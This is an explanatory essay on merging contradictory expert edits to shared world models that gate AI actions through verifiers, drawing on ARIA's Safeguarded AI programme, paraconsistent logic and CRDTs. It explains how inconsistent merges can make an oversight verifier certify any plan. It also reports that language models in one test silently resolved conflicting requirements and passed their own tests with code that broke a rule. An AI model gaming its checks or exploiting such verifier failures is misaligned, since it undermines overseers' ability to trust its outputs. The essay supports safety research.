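# Merging contradictory expert contributions to shared world models for AI oversight

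## The shared model, its contributors and what a merge decides

Some proposals for keeping AI systems safe rely on a *world model*, a formal description of how part of the world behaves. Before the AI acts, a separate program uses the model to calculate the action's consequences, and the action goes ahead only if the predicted risk is below a limit people have agreed on. A model of anything large, such as a power grid or a river system, draws on more fields than one person knows, so the people planning such models expect many experts to write and edit them together, with AI assistants doing part of the writing. The experts will sometimes contradict each other, and a person or a software rule must then decide what goes into the shared model. Because the AI's permissions depend on the model, resolving a dispute about a valve or a sensor can also change what the AI is allowed to do.

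The problem of combining contradictory contributions is much older than these proposals, though few of the people who have worked on it had in mind a model that grants or withholds permissions to a machine. Programmers face it when two people change the same file. Logicians have studied how to combine inconsistent sets of beliefs, statisticians have formulas for pooling experts' probabilities, and Wikipedia's editors argue over disputed sentences.

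### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the arrangement its general form. The paper uses the name *guaranteed safe AI* for a family of approaches with the same three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs change its surroundings. The *specification* is a formal statement of what counts as acceptable behaviour, often a limit on the probability of harm. The *verifier* is a program that takes the model, the specification and the AI (or one of its plans) and tries to produce a guarantee that the AI or plan meets the specification in the world the model describes.

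An AI that operates the gates of a reservoir might propose to open one gate by forty centimetres for the next three hours. The world model contains the inflow from the river, how fast water leaves through a gate at each opening, and the probability that a sensor or valve fails. The specification sets the highest tolerable probability of overflow. The verifier uses both to calculate whether the plan stays within that limit. If it does, the gate moves. Otherwise, the AI has to propose something else, or a simpler backup controller takes over.

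Without a world model, a verifier can check only relations between the AI's inputs and outputs, for instance that it never orders a gate to open by more than a metre. It can't check whether the valley will flood, because that requires a model of how outputs lead to outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover every potential future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. They also want the risk limit to be set through collective deliberation.

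The strongest guarantee is a formal proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs. A sound upper bound on the probability of a violation is weaker, and an estimate of such a bound that converges on the right value as the computation runs longer is weaker still. Dalrymple and colleagues want these guarantees because testing can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its precautions within a day.

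Engineers have built adequate world models by hand for controllers in aircraft and self-driving cars, where they know or control the surroundings. For systems that affect the economy, an ecosystem or the behaviour of human users, Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people can write a sufficiently accurate model unaided. They suggest, among other options, that language models write parts of it as probabilistic programs (programs that include chance) and that human specialists audit the result. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank kinds of world model from 0 (no model) to 5 (a specification that holds in every possible world, so that no model is necessary). A causal model that domain experts have fully audited is at level 3, above any black-box simulator and below a model proven to follow from the laws of physics. Any reservoir model based on what hydrologists and mechanical engineers know will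 be at about level 3.

### How an error in the model reaches the guarantee

Every guarantee of this kind depends on the model being accurate. If the world behaves as the model describes, the probability of an overflow is at most the stated bound. A more rigorous proof does not make it any more likely that the world behaves that way.

Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how much model error can weaken a proof. Suppose a proof shows that a plan meets its specification over *n* steps, and there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then one should believe that the plan meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For a 48-hour storm modelled in hourly steps, an error probability of one in a thousand per step gives 0.999^48, or about 95.3%. Even with a perfect proof, the risk of overflow could therefore be nearly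 5%. To keep the risk for the whole storm below 1%, the modellers would have to reduce ε to about one in five thousand.

That calculation is the favourable case because it assumes that somebody knows a bound for ε. If an engineer has entered the wrong closing time for a valve and nobody suspects it, nobody has an ε to put into the formula, and the verifier will issue the same certificate as it would for a correct model. Errors can also make the verifier too strict. If the valve closes more slowly in the model than in reality, the verifier will reject plans that would have been safe.

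Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. First, a model can and should include its own uncertainty, so that a less certain model yields a weaker guarantee. Second, the AI systems people fear most are those that could reliably carry out complicated plans, and if such planning is possible, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit, so that a regulator or an outside expert can challenge them.

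The last reply seems right, and it also explains why contradictions will turn up, since stating assumptions explicitly encourages other people to correct them. The second is weaker here because it shows at most that a good enough model could exist, not that a group of experts has written one. The first holds only while the uncertainty stays in the model. When two competent engineers disagree about a valve, their disagreement is evidence that the matter is uncertain, and a procedure that keeps only one engineer's figure deletes that evidence.

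Once the model is finished, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the model is inaccurate, with a trustworthy backup that can bring things to a safe state. They also suggest approving the AI for a limited period at a time, so that the verifier has a shorter period to cover. At a reservoir, such monitoring would catch some errors early. For example, a drifting river sensor may disagree with a second gauge downstream long before any flood. But a backup valve that closes too slowly under storm pressure may show nothing unusual until it is needed in a storm.

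### Edits, branches and merges

Planners of shared world models borrow their vocabulary from software development. An *edit* is a change to the model, such as a new statement, a deletion or a different number. A *version* is the state of the model after some sequence of edits. A *branch* is the line of versions that results when a contributor starts from one version and works separately from the others. The *base version* of two branches is the last version they had in common. A *merge* produces one model from two or more versions that people have edited separately. A *version control system* is software that records all this, and it is *distributed* if each contributor keeps a full copy with its history and can work without contact with the others.

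The base version shows who changed what. Suppose one branch gives a valve's closing time as 60 seconds and another gives it as 90. Nobody can tell from those two numbers alone which is the correction. If the base version has 90, only the first contributor changed the value, and a merge tool can accept 60 automatically. If the base version has 75, both contributors changed it, and the tool reports a *conflict* for a person to settle.

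Ordinary tools of this sort compare lines of text without access to their meaning, so they can miss contradictions in a world model. Suppose an engineer lowers the largest possible opening of a gate from two metres to one, while on another branch an operator adds an emergency procedure that opens the same gate by a metre and a half. The edits are on different lines, so a text tool combines them without warning, and the merged model contains a procedure that the gate cannot carry out. To catch this, software has to check a rule such as "no procedure may open a gate further than the gate can go". Such a rule, which every accepted version must satisfy, is called an *integrity constraint*.

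### The Safeguarded AI programme

The most concrete attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run since mid-2024 by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. David Dalrymple, first author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, was the programme's first director.

ARIA planned for shared authorship from the beginning. In the workflow set out in *Safeguarded AI*, its April 2024 call for theory proposals, groups of people and human-level AIs first write the formal description together. The description should define a class of probabilistic models, and a system counts as safe only if the probability of harm stays under society's limit for every model in the class. ARIA mentioned credal sets as a baseline. These are sets of probability distributions that modellers keep together because the evidence does not single one out. Where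 two subsystems run side by side, their models would have to agree at the boundary. For example, a model of a river and a model of a dam must give the same figure for how much water passes between the river and the dam.

The same call asks for version control through incremental updates, or "patches". A change to one component should carry through to the whole system, and the proof certificates should then need only incremental changes too. A certificate applies to one version of the model, so without an efficient way to repair certificates, the verifier would have to start over after each merge.

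In February 2025 ARIA offered £14.2 million for software to support a *gatekeeper*, its word for a system that uses a world model and specifications to monitor other AI agents and keep their behaviour safe. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) lists the requirements, starting with a distributed version control system for world models and specifications, built on principles from database theory. It also lists a framework of permissions and automatic checks that a model is well formed. Other teams would design interfaces for specialists to audit and edit the models, and to revise them when a counterexample turned up.

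The programme's aim then changed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explained why he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. General AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought that many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's money. The £18 million for that work went mainly into the modelling and proof tools. Nora Ammann, by then the programme's director, adds a political reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026. The original plan was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. Ammann judged that timely international agreement on this had become less likely, so she turned the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Work on physical systems,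 including water operations, is still planned for later.

Merging is no less important under the new direction, and the 2026 thesis is the most specific of ARIA's documents on it. Ammann wants the software to store models, specifications and proofs as structured objects, and to merge those objects instead of text. When changes conflict, the software should identify the constraint that their combination violates. In the gate example, contributors would see the rule about maximum openings, whereas a text tool would at best show them two altered lines. The system should keep both abandoned and successful branches as *provenance*, the record of who made a statement, when, and on what evidence. Each AI agent would work on its own copy, and the copies would exchange changes later. With many agents writing at once, branches would diverge constantly and merges would be routine.

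Ammann presents these desiderata as current thinking, and they leave a gap where experts' assumptions conflict. Under her plan, the database would accept a theorem only with a proof, so any theorem in it would be true as long as the proof checker and the axioms are sound. But a claim like "the backup valve closes in time" is not a theorem, and it enters the database as an assumption on an expert's authority. If another expert enters the opposite, a proof checker can show that the two contradict each other but cannot determine which is right. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and surrounding assumptions as proving becomes automatic, and she wants people to audit those parts. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the £20 million call for cybersecurity projects, acknowledges that proofs about software remove errors only relative to a specification, which may be incomplete,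 and that the underlying assumptions may fail in use. ARIA is therefore looking for an independent team to attack whatever the other teams have verified.

No publicly known system yet constrains a deployed AI with a world model that many experts edit together. The current web page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the machine-learning strand as cancelled and the gatekeeper applications as repurposed. It invites cybersecurity proposals on a rolling basis but does not yet name the first successful teams. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some theory teams as still working and others as finished. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

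The closest thing to a many-expert model on the pages of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* is SAILS, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its researchers interviewed more than eighty industry professionals and built mathematical models of supply-chain processes. Because a small team wrote the models, it could use its own judgement if two interviewees contradicted each other. That method is workable for eighty interviews, but it probably wouldn't work for a model that thousands of people and AI agents revise every day.

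### Three experts and a reservoir

A small invented case is enough to show what is at stake in a merge. An AI may operate the gates of a reservoir unattended in heavy rain only if that is safe. Three statements matter:

- R: the upstream sensor is reliable.
- V: the backup valve closes in time.
- S: it is safe for the AI to operate the gates unattended in heavy rain.

Everyone accepts the integrity constraint that S is true if and only if R and V are both true. Everyone also accepts the specification that the probability of an overflow in any one storm must not exceed 0.01. Three experts work on separate branches. Each enters a verdict on R, V and S and an estimate of the probability of overflow if the AI runs the gates alone.

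| Expert | R (sensor reliable) | V (valve closes in time) | S (safe unattended) | Overflow probability per storm | Within the limit of 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | true | true | 0.0005 | yes |
| B | true | false | false | 0.02 | no |
| C | false | true | false | 0.05 | no |

None of the three has made a mistake in logic, since each row satisfies the constraint and has a verdict on S that fits its probability. A disagrees with B about the valve and with C about the sensor. B and C disagree about both but agree that the AI should not be alone at the gates.

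If the verifier uses A's version, it will approve unattended operation, because A's risk estimate is a twentieth of the limit. It will refuse with B's version, which puts the risk at twice the limit, and with C's, which puts it at five times the limit. Each result is correct relative to the model used. The AI, the specification and the verifier are the same in all three cases, so the difference in permission comes from the choice of version.

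The merge can combine parts of each expert's version. A person settling the conflicts between A and B line by line might accept B's view of the valve and A's view of safety. The result would have R true, V false and S true, which breaks the constraint. The kind of software Ammann describes would reject this result and identify the broken constraint, but it would not show whether the valve closes in time.

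If the reservoir has ten heavy storms a year, A expects an overflow about once in two centuries, B once in five years and C every second year. The limit is equivalent to one overflow in ten years. Wrongly following A could flood the valley. Wrongly following B or C also has a drawback, because a human operator still has to be there to move the gates in a storm.

Finding out which expert is right by observing storms would take a long time. The chance of fifty storms in a row without an overflow is about 98% if A is right, 36% if B is right and 8% if C is right. Five years without an overflow would therefore count heavily against C but do little to distinguish A from B, and somebody would have to decide whether the AI could run the gates before that evidence came in. Testing the valve under storm pressure would be quicker. Until someone does, the merged model has to include some assumption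 about V, and the verifier will use that assumption in its calculations.

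## What counts as a contradiction between two edits

Experts A and B disagree about a fact, and a test of the valve under storm pressure would settle it. Tests can't settle some other conflicts between edits. For example, two contributors may use the same name for different gates, or agree on how often a valve fails but not on whether that is too often. The table separates six kinds of conflict. In the table, *schema* means the model's declared types, relations and limits, such as a rule that every valve has exactly one closing time.

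| Conflict | What happens | Reservoir example |
|---|---|---|
| Edit collision | Two contributors change the same text or field | One changes the valve's closing time from 75 seconds to 60, the other changes it to 90 |
| Schema violation | The merged model has two values where the schema allows one | The base version has no closing time, and each contributor adds a separate one |
| Joint inconsistency | Statements that are each consistent alone cannot all be true | One branch adds R, another adds V, a third adds "not S" |
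| Naming mismatch | Contributors use two words for one thing, or one word for two | "Gate 2" is the second gate from the left bank on one branch and from the right bank on the other |
| Rival estimates | Contributors give different probabilities or different causes | A puts the risk of overflow at 0.0005 per storm, B at 0.02 |
| Hidden value dispute | Contributors disagree about acceptable risk but write it down as a fact | Two engineers both think the valve fails in one storm in fifty; one enters V as true, the other as false |

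An edit collision concerns the model's edit history and may have nothing to do with what is true. For example, two people who reword the same comment collide without contradicting each other. CRDTs are data structures whose copies always reach the same state once they have received the same edits. In *Semantic Conflict Model for Collaborative Data Structures*, Semenov and Aksenov (2026) object that CRDTs usually resolve collisions by a built-in rule that users don't see.

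A schema violation can arise without any collision. In the table's example, each edit adds a new closing time, so the valve ends up with two closing times, but a merge tool has no changed field to report. In *Towards Development with Multi-Version Models*, Barkowsky and Giese (2022) therefore look for such violations separately from merge conflicts. Their method reports the violations that will occur whatever people decide during the merge.

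Joint inconsistency takes more reasoning to find. Together, R, V and "not S" violate the constraint that S is true if and only if both R and V are, yet any two of the three are compatible with it. In *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Nentidis, Akasiadis and colleagues (2025) call a minimal set of statements that cannot all be true an *explanation* of the inconsistency. Here the explanation consists of the three statements and the constraint. Dropping any one of them restores consistency, but logic alone doesn't determine which to drop.

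Checking statements two at a time would miss that conflict, but the number of combinations grows quickly when larger groups are checked. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) searched for incompatible pairs of rules in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. The paper's 405 rules form about 82,000 pairs and would form 11 million triples. Even to check pairs, the researchers had to sort the rules into 32 groups by topic and have a language model examine each group. They confirmed, for example, that a rule against changing parts of a text that the user did not ask to change can conflict with a rule that code should run. No answer obeys both rules if a user wants comments added to code that contains a syntax error and wants only the code back.

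A plain consistency check can miss conflicts that appear only in particular situations. Suppose one contributor adds "open gate 1 if the water passes twelve metres" and another adds "keep gate 1 shut while a boat is in the channel". Both rules can hold if the water never passes twelve metres while a boat is in the channel, so the merged model is consistent. But the model also implies that this will never happen, which neither contributor meant to assert.

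*FCP* (Shashank, 2026), a protocol for checking AI-written designs and code against the request behind them, says requirements conflict when there is a concrete sequence of inputs for which no response satisfies them all. One of the test cases is a shop with free shipping from $50 and a rule that adding items must never lower the bill. With shipping, a $49.99 basket costs $54.98, but a $50.00 basket costs $50.00. Three language models noticed the conflict, and each resolved it differently. Each wrote between 134 and 745 tests and passed them all with code that broke one of the shop's rules. If an AI assistant resolved a conflict this way while drafting an edit, the merge software would have no conflict to detect.

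### Contradictions that disappear on inspection

Many apparent contradictions are not real. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, checked 700 random facts from the English Wikipedia against the rest of the encyclopedia. Their software flagged 44 as contradictory, and people confirmed 23 (3.3% of the sample), so almost half of the flags were false alarms. Rounding, missing dates, shared names and differences of viewpoint typically cause such false alarms, and they will turn up in world models too. In a larger collection of 331 contradictions, 55% involved numbers, and many of these numbers were off by only one. A formal model with a schema should contain fewer numerical contradictions than an encyclopedia in prose.

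Two measurements made under different conditions can differ without contradicting each other. One engineer records that the valve closed in 60 seconds in a dry test, and another that it took 75 seconds with the reservoir half full. Both records are correct. They conflict only if the schema has a single field for closing time and no place for the conditions, so the right response is to change the schema. Values from different dates, such as 60 seconds in 2019 and 75 seconds in 2026, can also both stand. The verifier still needs one figure for tonight's storm, and the newer value is usually the better choice unless someone has repaired the valve since it was measured.

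A general rule and its exception contradict each other if contributors write both as unconditional statements. "Gate 1 stays shut at low water" is incompatible with "gate 1 opens for the monthly inspection, at any water level", but adding "except during inspections" to the general rule removes the contradiction. Xie and colleagues told their software to report a conflict only if exceptions and examples elsewhere in the document did not resolve it. A manual check still confirmed only five of the software's 13 candidate conflicts.

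Contradictions between coarse and fine models are harder to judge. A coarse model might treat the reservoir as a tank with a single water level, while a fine one includes the wind that pushes water up against the dam. Read literally, their water levels at the dam conflict. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that the right amount of detail depends on the specification, which suggests comparing the models only on the quantity the specification limits. If the coarse model puts the risk of overflow at 0.008 or less and the fine one puts it at 0.003, both can be right, but if the coarse model puts it at 0.003 or less and the fine one at 0.008, at least one is wrong. Causal diagrams raise the same difficulty. A hydrologist may draw an arrow straight from rain to water level, while an engineer draws a chain through debris and a blocked gate. Friedenberg and Halpern (2020), in *Combining the Causal Judgments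 of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, define when such differently structured diagrams are compatible.

Whether two estimates contradict each other depends on how people record them. "The risk is 0.0005" contradicts "the risk is 0.02", but "A estimates 0.0005" and "B estimates 0.02" are both true. Attributing the estimates keeps the database consistent but doesn't give the verifier a number, so somebody still has to pool them or plan for both. Asking experts for the number behind a verdict also reveals when they disagree about values. If two engineers who disagree about V both answer "one storm in fifty", testing the valve won't resolve their disagreement, which should be settled in the specification. A and B's estimates of overflow differ by a factor of forty, so their dispute is at least partly about facts.

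### What follows from a contradiction

In classical logic, a single contradiction is enough to prove every statement, including "it is safe to open every gate fully tonight".

1. V, from A's branch.
2. Not V, from B's branch.
3. V or P. This follows from line 1, because an "or" statement is true if either side is.
4. P. This follows from lines 2 and 3, because one of V and P is true and V is not.

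Logicians call this *explosion*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996, revised 2026) credits the argument to William of Soissons, a twelfth-century logician.

If a merge leaves both V and "not V" in the model, a proof-based verifier can therefore certify S, "not S" and the safety of any plan. A verifier that searches for counterexamples also fails. It looks for a situation that the model allows and in which the plan causes a flood, but an inconsistent model allows no situations, so the verifier finds no counterexample and passes the plan. Using probabilities does not prevent this. ARIA's 2024 call proposes testing a system against every model in a class, but if the class must satisfy both A's and B's statements, it has no members and every system passes.

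Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, found a real contradiction while translating a mathematical handbook into Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The handbook lists the zeros of a certain function by absolute value, but the AI-written translation assumed that their real parts kept increasing, which contradicted its other assumptions. Language-model judges accepted the theorem as faithful, and the proof compiled. Mei and Douglas exposed the error by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checking whether the proof still worked. When a proof passes this test, the most likely reason is that its assumptions contradict each other. The check needs a finished proof and catches only proofs that use the contradiction. In one set of research-level statements, eight of its twelve alarms were false.

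Merging assumptions can cause errors even when they don't contradict each other. An early version of FCP pooled the assumptions from two independent readings of a requirement. An assumption from one reading hid a problem when the software compared the two readings, and Shashank traces all of that version's false assurances to this. The later version evaluates each reading under its own assumptions.

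### Logics that tolerate contradictions

One way to avoid explosion is to use a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives shared databases as a reason to use such logics, because a computer that takes information from several sources will often hold contradictions, and no clean-up is certain to find them all.

In the logic LP, a statement can be true, false or both. An inference is valid if it never leads from premises that are each true or both to a conclusion that is only false. Let V be both and P only false. Then "not V" is both, and so is "V or P", but P is only false, so the step to line 4 is invalid. But the same step is ordinary good reasoning. An operator uses it to conclude that gate 2 is leaking from knowing that water is escaping through gate 1 or gate 2 and that gate 1 is shut. LP also gives up the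 inference from "X" and "if X then Y" to "Y", at least when "if X then Y" means "not X or Y". LP can therefore block warnings as well as unsafe permissions, since a controller reasoning in it could accept "the water has passed twelve metres" and "if it has, sound the alarm" without being able to derive that the alarm should sound.

In 1948, the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski took a different approach with his *discussive logic*, in which a statement holds if at least one participant asserts it, but statements from different participants do not combine. B asserts R and C asserts V, but "R and V" does not follow, so nobody can derive a permission that both of them refuse. This is a serious drawback for a shared model, which is meant to combine a hydrologist's inflow figures with an engineer's valve data. Also, once A joins the discussion, S holds simply because A asserts it.

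*Adaptive logics* recover some of the lost reasoning. They use the classical rules until a contradiction appears, then withdraw the conclusions that depended on the disputed statements. So a gatekeeper might have to withdraw a permission after the gate has already moved.

The four-valued logic in *Queries With Exact Truth Values in Paraconsistent Description Logics* (Bienvenu, Bourgaux and Kozhemiachenko, 2024) may be the most promising version for oversight. A statement can be true, false, both or neither, and users can ask whether it is exactly true, with no evidence against it. Since the three experts assert both S and "not S", S gets the value "both", and a gatekeeper that requires exact truth would keep a human at the gates. But this protection depends on how the rules are worded. In the paper's example, a university database lists Ann as an associate professor and also as the head of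 a department, a post that makes her a full professor. In classical logic, it follows that Ann is a course. In the four-valued logic it doesn't, provided the rule is written as "full professors are not associate professors". If it is written as "nothing is both a full professor and an associate professor", which means the same in classical logic, the explosion returns.

Another option is to reason from *repairs*, the largest consistent parts of the model. The experts' verdicts have four repairs, one for each way of settling R and V. None of the experts believes the one in which both are false. S follows from one repair and "not S" from the other three. A gatekeeper that accepts any conclusion that follows from at least one repair would let the AI run the gates, while one that requires a conclusion to follow from every repair would derive neither S nor "not S" and refuse. Thirty independent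 yes-or-no disputes produce more than a billion repairs. According to *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (2026), checking every repair is hard in the worst case even for very simple languages.

### How far software can find contradictions

How hard it is to detect a contradiction depends on the language the model is written in. In propositional logic, where statements like R and V have no internal structure, a program can in principle try every combination of true and false. R, V and S have eight combinations, and the constraint allows four of them. A hundred statements have more than 10^30. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, but modern solvers can solve many large problems that arise in practice.

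Description logics, which underlie most formal vocabularies, add classes and relations, so contributors can write "every gate has a backup valve". Checking consistency is still decidable, meaning a program always finishes with the right answer, but the worst cases take far longer. For SROIQ, the logic behind the web standard OWL 2, the worst-case time grows like an exponential of an exponential. *Bound Your Models! How to Make OWL an ASP Modeling Language* (2015) notes that people use the language anyway because the worst cases are artificial. Fixing the set of individuals in advance reduces the difficulty to that of propositional logic. This is reasonable for a reservoir with a known number of gates, but less so for an ecosystem.

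In full first-order logic, which allows statements about all objects of any kind, no general procedure can decide whether a set of statements contains a contradiction. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved this independently in 1936. A program that works through all possible proofs will eventually find a contradiction if there is one. If there is none, the program may run forever, so someone still waiting for a result can't tell whether a contradiction exists. Modellers can sometimes prove that a model is consistent by fully describing one storm in which all of its statements hold.

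Database size is a problem even in the easier languages. Nentidis and colleagues report that methods for finding every explanation of an inconsistency do not scale to large databases, and that faster methods miss some explanations. One fast method checks the facts about each individual separately. If one contributor writes "backup valve" and another writes "BV-1", the method may never compare their contradictory statements, even when a third statement records that both names refer to the same valve.

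## Automatic convergence with CRDTs

Before anyone can settle a contradiction in a shared model, the contributors' copies have to contain the same edits. Experts and AI agents who work separately will receive each other's edits late, twice or in different orders, and some of them will be offline for days. Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) guarantee that their copies still end up identical. In *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, Preguiça, Baquero and Shapiro (2018) also require that anyone can change any copy without coordinating with the other copies. Neither property prevents the merged model from contradicting itself.

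### Why the copies end up the same

In a *state-based* CRDT, each copy occasionally sends its whole state to another copy, which merges it into its own. Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues (2011), in *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, showed that the copies converge under these conditions, provided that states keep getting through and every operation finishes:

- The possible states have a partial order ≤, and any two states x and y have a *least upper bound*, written x ⊔ y. This is a state at or above both x and y, and at or below every other state that is above both. Mathematicians call a set with such an order a *join-semilattice*.
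- Merging x and y gives x ⊔ y.
- Updates never move a state downwards. If an update turns s into s′, then s ≤ s′.

The simplest example is a *grow-only set*, where people can add elements but not remove them. One set is below another if the other contains all its elements, and the merge is the union, so {a} ⊔ {b} = {a, b}.

Because the merge is a least upper bound, it has three algebraic properties, each of which handles a network problem. It is commutative (x ⊔ y = y ⊔ x), so it doesn't matter whose state arrives first. It is associative ((x ⊔ y) ⊔ z = x ⊔ (y ⊔ z)), so the copies can merge in any grouping. It is idempotent (x ⊔ x = x), so a state that arrives twice has the same effect as one that arrives once.

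Shapiro and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *strong eventual consistency*. Every update that reaches one working copy eventually reaches all of them, every operation finishes, and any two copies that have received the same updates are in equivalent states. Ordinary eventual consistency requires only that such copies eventually become equivalent. A system with this weaker guarantee can apply an update, discover a conflict and roll the update back, but the copies have to agree on what to roll back. CRDTs need no such agreement, and they keep working even if all copies but one crash. The guarantee assumes that every copy follows the protocol, which a hostile contributor's copy might not.

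Copies can also send each other single updates instead of whole states. They then converge if all *concurrent* updates commute, where two updates are concurrent if neither contributor had received the other's update when making their own. Shapiro and colleagues proved that either kind of CRDT can emulate the other, so the choice is mostly about efficiency. Sending whole states takes a lot of bandwidth if the model is large. *ConflictSync* (Gomes, Rodrigues and Baquero, 2025) reduced the traffic by up to 18 times by splitting each state into its smallest parts and sending little beyond the parts the other copy lacks.

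### Three ways to store the verdict on the valve

Suppose the three reservoir experts are offline when they enter their verdicts on V, the statement that the backup valve closes in time. A enters "true" at 14:00, B enters "false" at 14:05 and C enters "true" at 14:10. The merged model's entry for V depends on which data type holds it.

With a grow-only set of signed statements, every copy ends up with "A: true", "B: false" and "C: true". No statement is lost, but nobody can withdraw one either, so if B later tests the valve and finds that it does close in time, B's "false" stays in the set. A common remedy is to add a second grow-only set for removed statements and show only the statements in the first set that are not in the second.

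Once people can remove statements, the designer has to decide what happens if one contributor adds a statement while another removes it. The addition could win, or the removal could, or, as Shapiro and colleagues point out, the copy with the highest IP address could. Each of these rules makes the copies converge, whether or not the contributor it favors is right.

If additions win, two engineers who each remove a contradiction can bring it back. Suppose the model contains both V and "not V". One engineer deletes "not V" and enters V again to confirm it, while another deletes V and enters "not V" again. Each now has a consistent copy. But neither deletion covers the other engineer's new entry, so the merged model contains both statements. If the engineers had worked one after the other, only the later verdict would have remained.

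A *last-writer-wins register* stores one value and a timestamp, and a merge keeps the value with the later timestamp. Here V ends up true because C wrote last. B's objection disappears without notice. Semenov and Aksenov treat this loss as a real conflict, even though the data type counts as conflict-free. The timestamp usually comes from the writer's own clock. If B's clock is ten minutes fast, B's edit is stamped 14:15 and V ends up false, so the AI's permission could depend on whether one writer's clock is accurate.

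Using a separate register for each statement can also make the merged model inconsistent when each expert's own model is consistent. Suppose B and C each satisfy the constraint that S (it is safe for the AI to operate the gates unattended) is true if and only if R (the sensor is reliable) and V are both true. If the last writes are B's "true" to R, C's "true" to V, and B's "false" to S, the merged model breaks this constraint.

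A *multi-value register* keeps all concurrent values and drops a value only when somebody who has seen it writes a new one. Software can recognise such a write with a *vector clock*, a list with one counter per contributor. Each contributor raises their own counter with each write, so A's write carries [1, 0, 0], B's [0, 1, 0] and C's [0, 0, 1]. None of these lists is at least as large as another in every position, so the writes are concurrent and V holds both "true" and "false". If B then receives the other verdicts, tests the valve and writes "true", the new write carries [1, 2, 1]. This list is at least as large as all three earlier ones in every position, so B's new value replaces the earlier values.

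For oversight, the multi-value register is the best of the three because a disagreement about V stays visible until somebody resolves it. But the verifier can't calculate with two values, so the people who run the system would need an extra rule, such as keeping a human at the gates while V has more than one value.

### How consistent edits merge into a contradiction

Even a multi-value register misses contradictions between different statements. Suppose the base version contains only the constraint on S. One expert adds S, and the new version is consistent because R, V and S can all be true. On another branch, an expert adds "not V", and that version is also consistent because V and S can both be false. But the union contains S, "not V" and the constraint, and S requires V, so no situation satisfies all three. The registers for S and V each hold only one value, so neither shows a conflict.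 Every copy converges on this model, and because a contradiction implies everything, a verifier could use any copy to certify any plan.

Shapiro and colleagues call this kind of problem a conflict, which they define as a combination of concurrent updates that may each be correct but together violate an *invariant* (an integrity constraint). Their example is a graph in which every arrow must connect two existing points. This constraint fails if one contributor deletes a point while another adds an arrow from it. The designer can remove the arrow, restore the point, or delay the deletion until all concurrent additions have arrived, which means waiting for the other copies. Shapiro and colleagues chose to hide the arrow because they were thinking of a map of web links, where broken links are normal. In a causal model of a reservoir, the same rule could hide the arrow from debris to a blocked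 gate.

They left open which invariants a CRDT can maintain. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) gave a general condition, *invariant confluence*, in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*. Suppose two versions developed from a common ancestor through permitted edits and merges, and every version along the way satisfied the invariant. If merging two such versions always produces a version that also satisfies the invariant, the edits are invariant confluent with respect to it.

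By their theorem, copies can satisfy the invariant at all times, respond to every edit without waiting for other copies, and still converge if and only if the edits are invariant confluent. Confluence is sufficient because if merging valid versions always gives a valid version, each copy only has to check its own edits. To see why it is necessary, suppose two copies have lost contact and receive edits that are valid separately but not together. Neither copy can check whether the other has accepted its edit. If both accept, the merged version is invalid. To prevent that, at least one has to refuse or wait, or the two must never merge.

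Whether the condition holds depends on the combination of the rule and the edits. The table adapts results from Bailis and colleagues to the reservoir, except in the rows on consistency.

| Rule | Permitted edits | Safe without coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| No valve record has an empty closing time | any | yes |
| No two valves have the same number | contributors pick specific numbers | no |
| No two valves have the same number | each copy assigns numbers from its own range | yes |
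| Every valve belongs to an existing gate | adding valves | yes |
| Every valve belongs to an existing gate | deleting gates | no |
| Permitted releases total less than 100 m³ per second | raising a release | no |
| Permitted releases total less than 100 m³ per second | lowering a release | yes |
| The model is logically consistent | adding any statement that is consistent with one's own copy | no |
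| The model is logically consistent | only deleting statements | yes |

A single counterexample shows that an invariant fails the condition, and the merge of S with "not V" is a counterexample for consistency. Better merge software cannot solve this problem. As long as contributors may add any statement that is consistent with their own copy, some pairs of additions will contradict each other, so the copies have to communicate before accepting them. Deletions cannot break consistency because any part of a consistent set of statements is consistent.

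Adding theorems that follow from the base version is also safe, since they can't contradict a consistent base or each other. In the database that Nora Ammann describes for ARIA, proved theorems could therefore spread between copies without coordination while the assumptions stayed fixed. Adding an assumption would need coordination. So would deleting one, because somebody might be adding a theorem whose proof depends on it, just as a colleague might be adding a valve to a gate that someone else is deleting.

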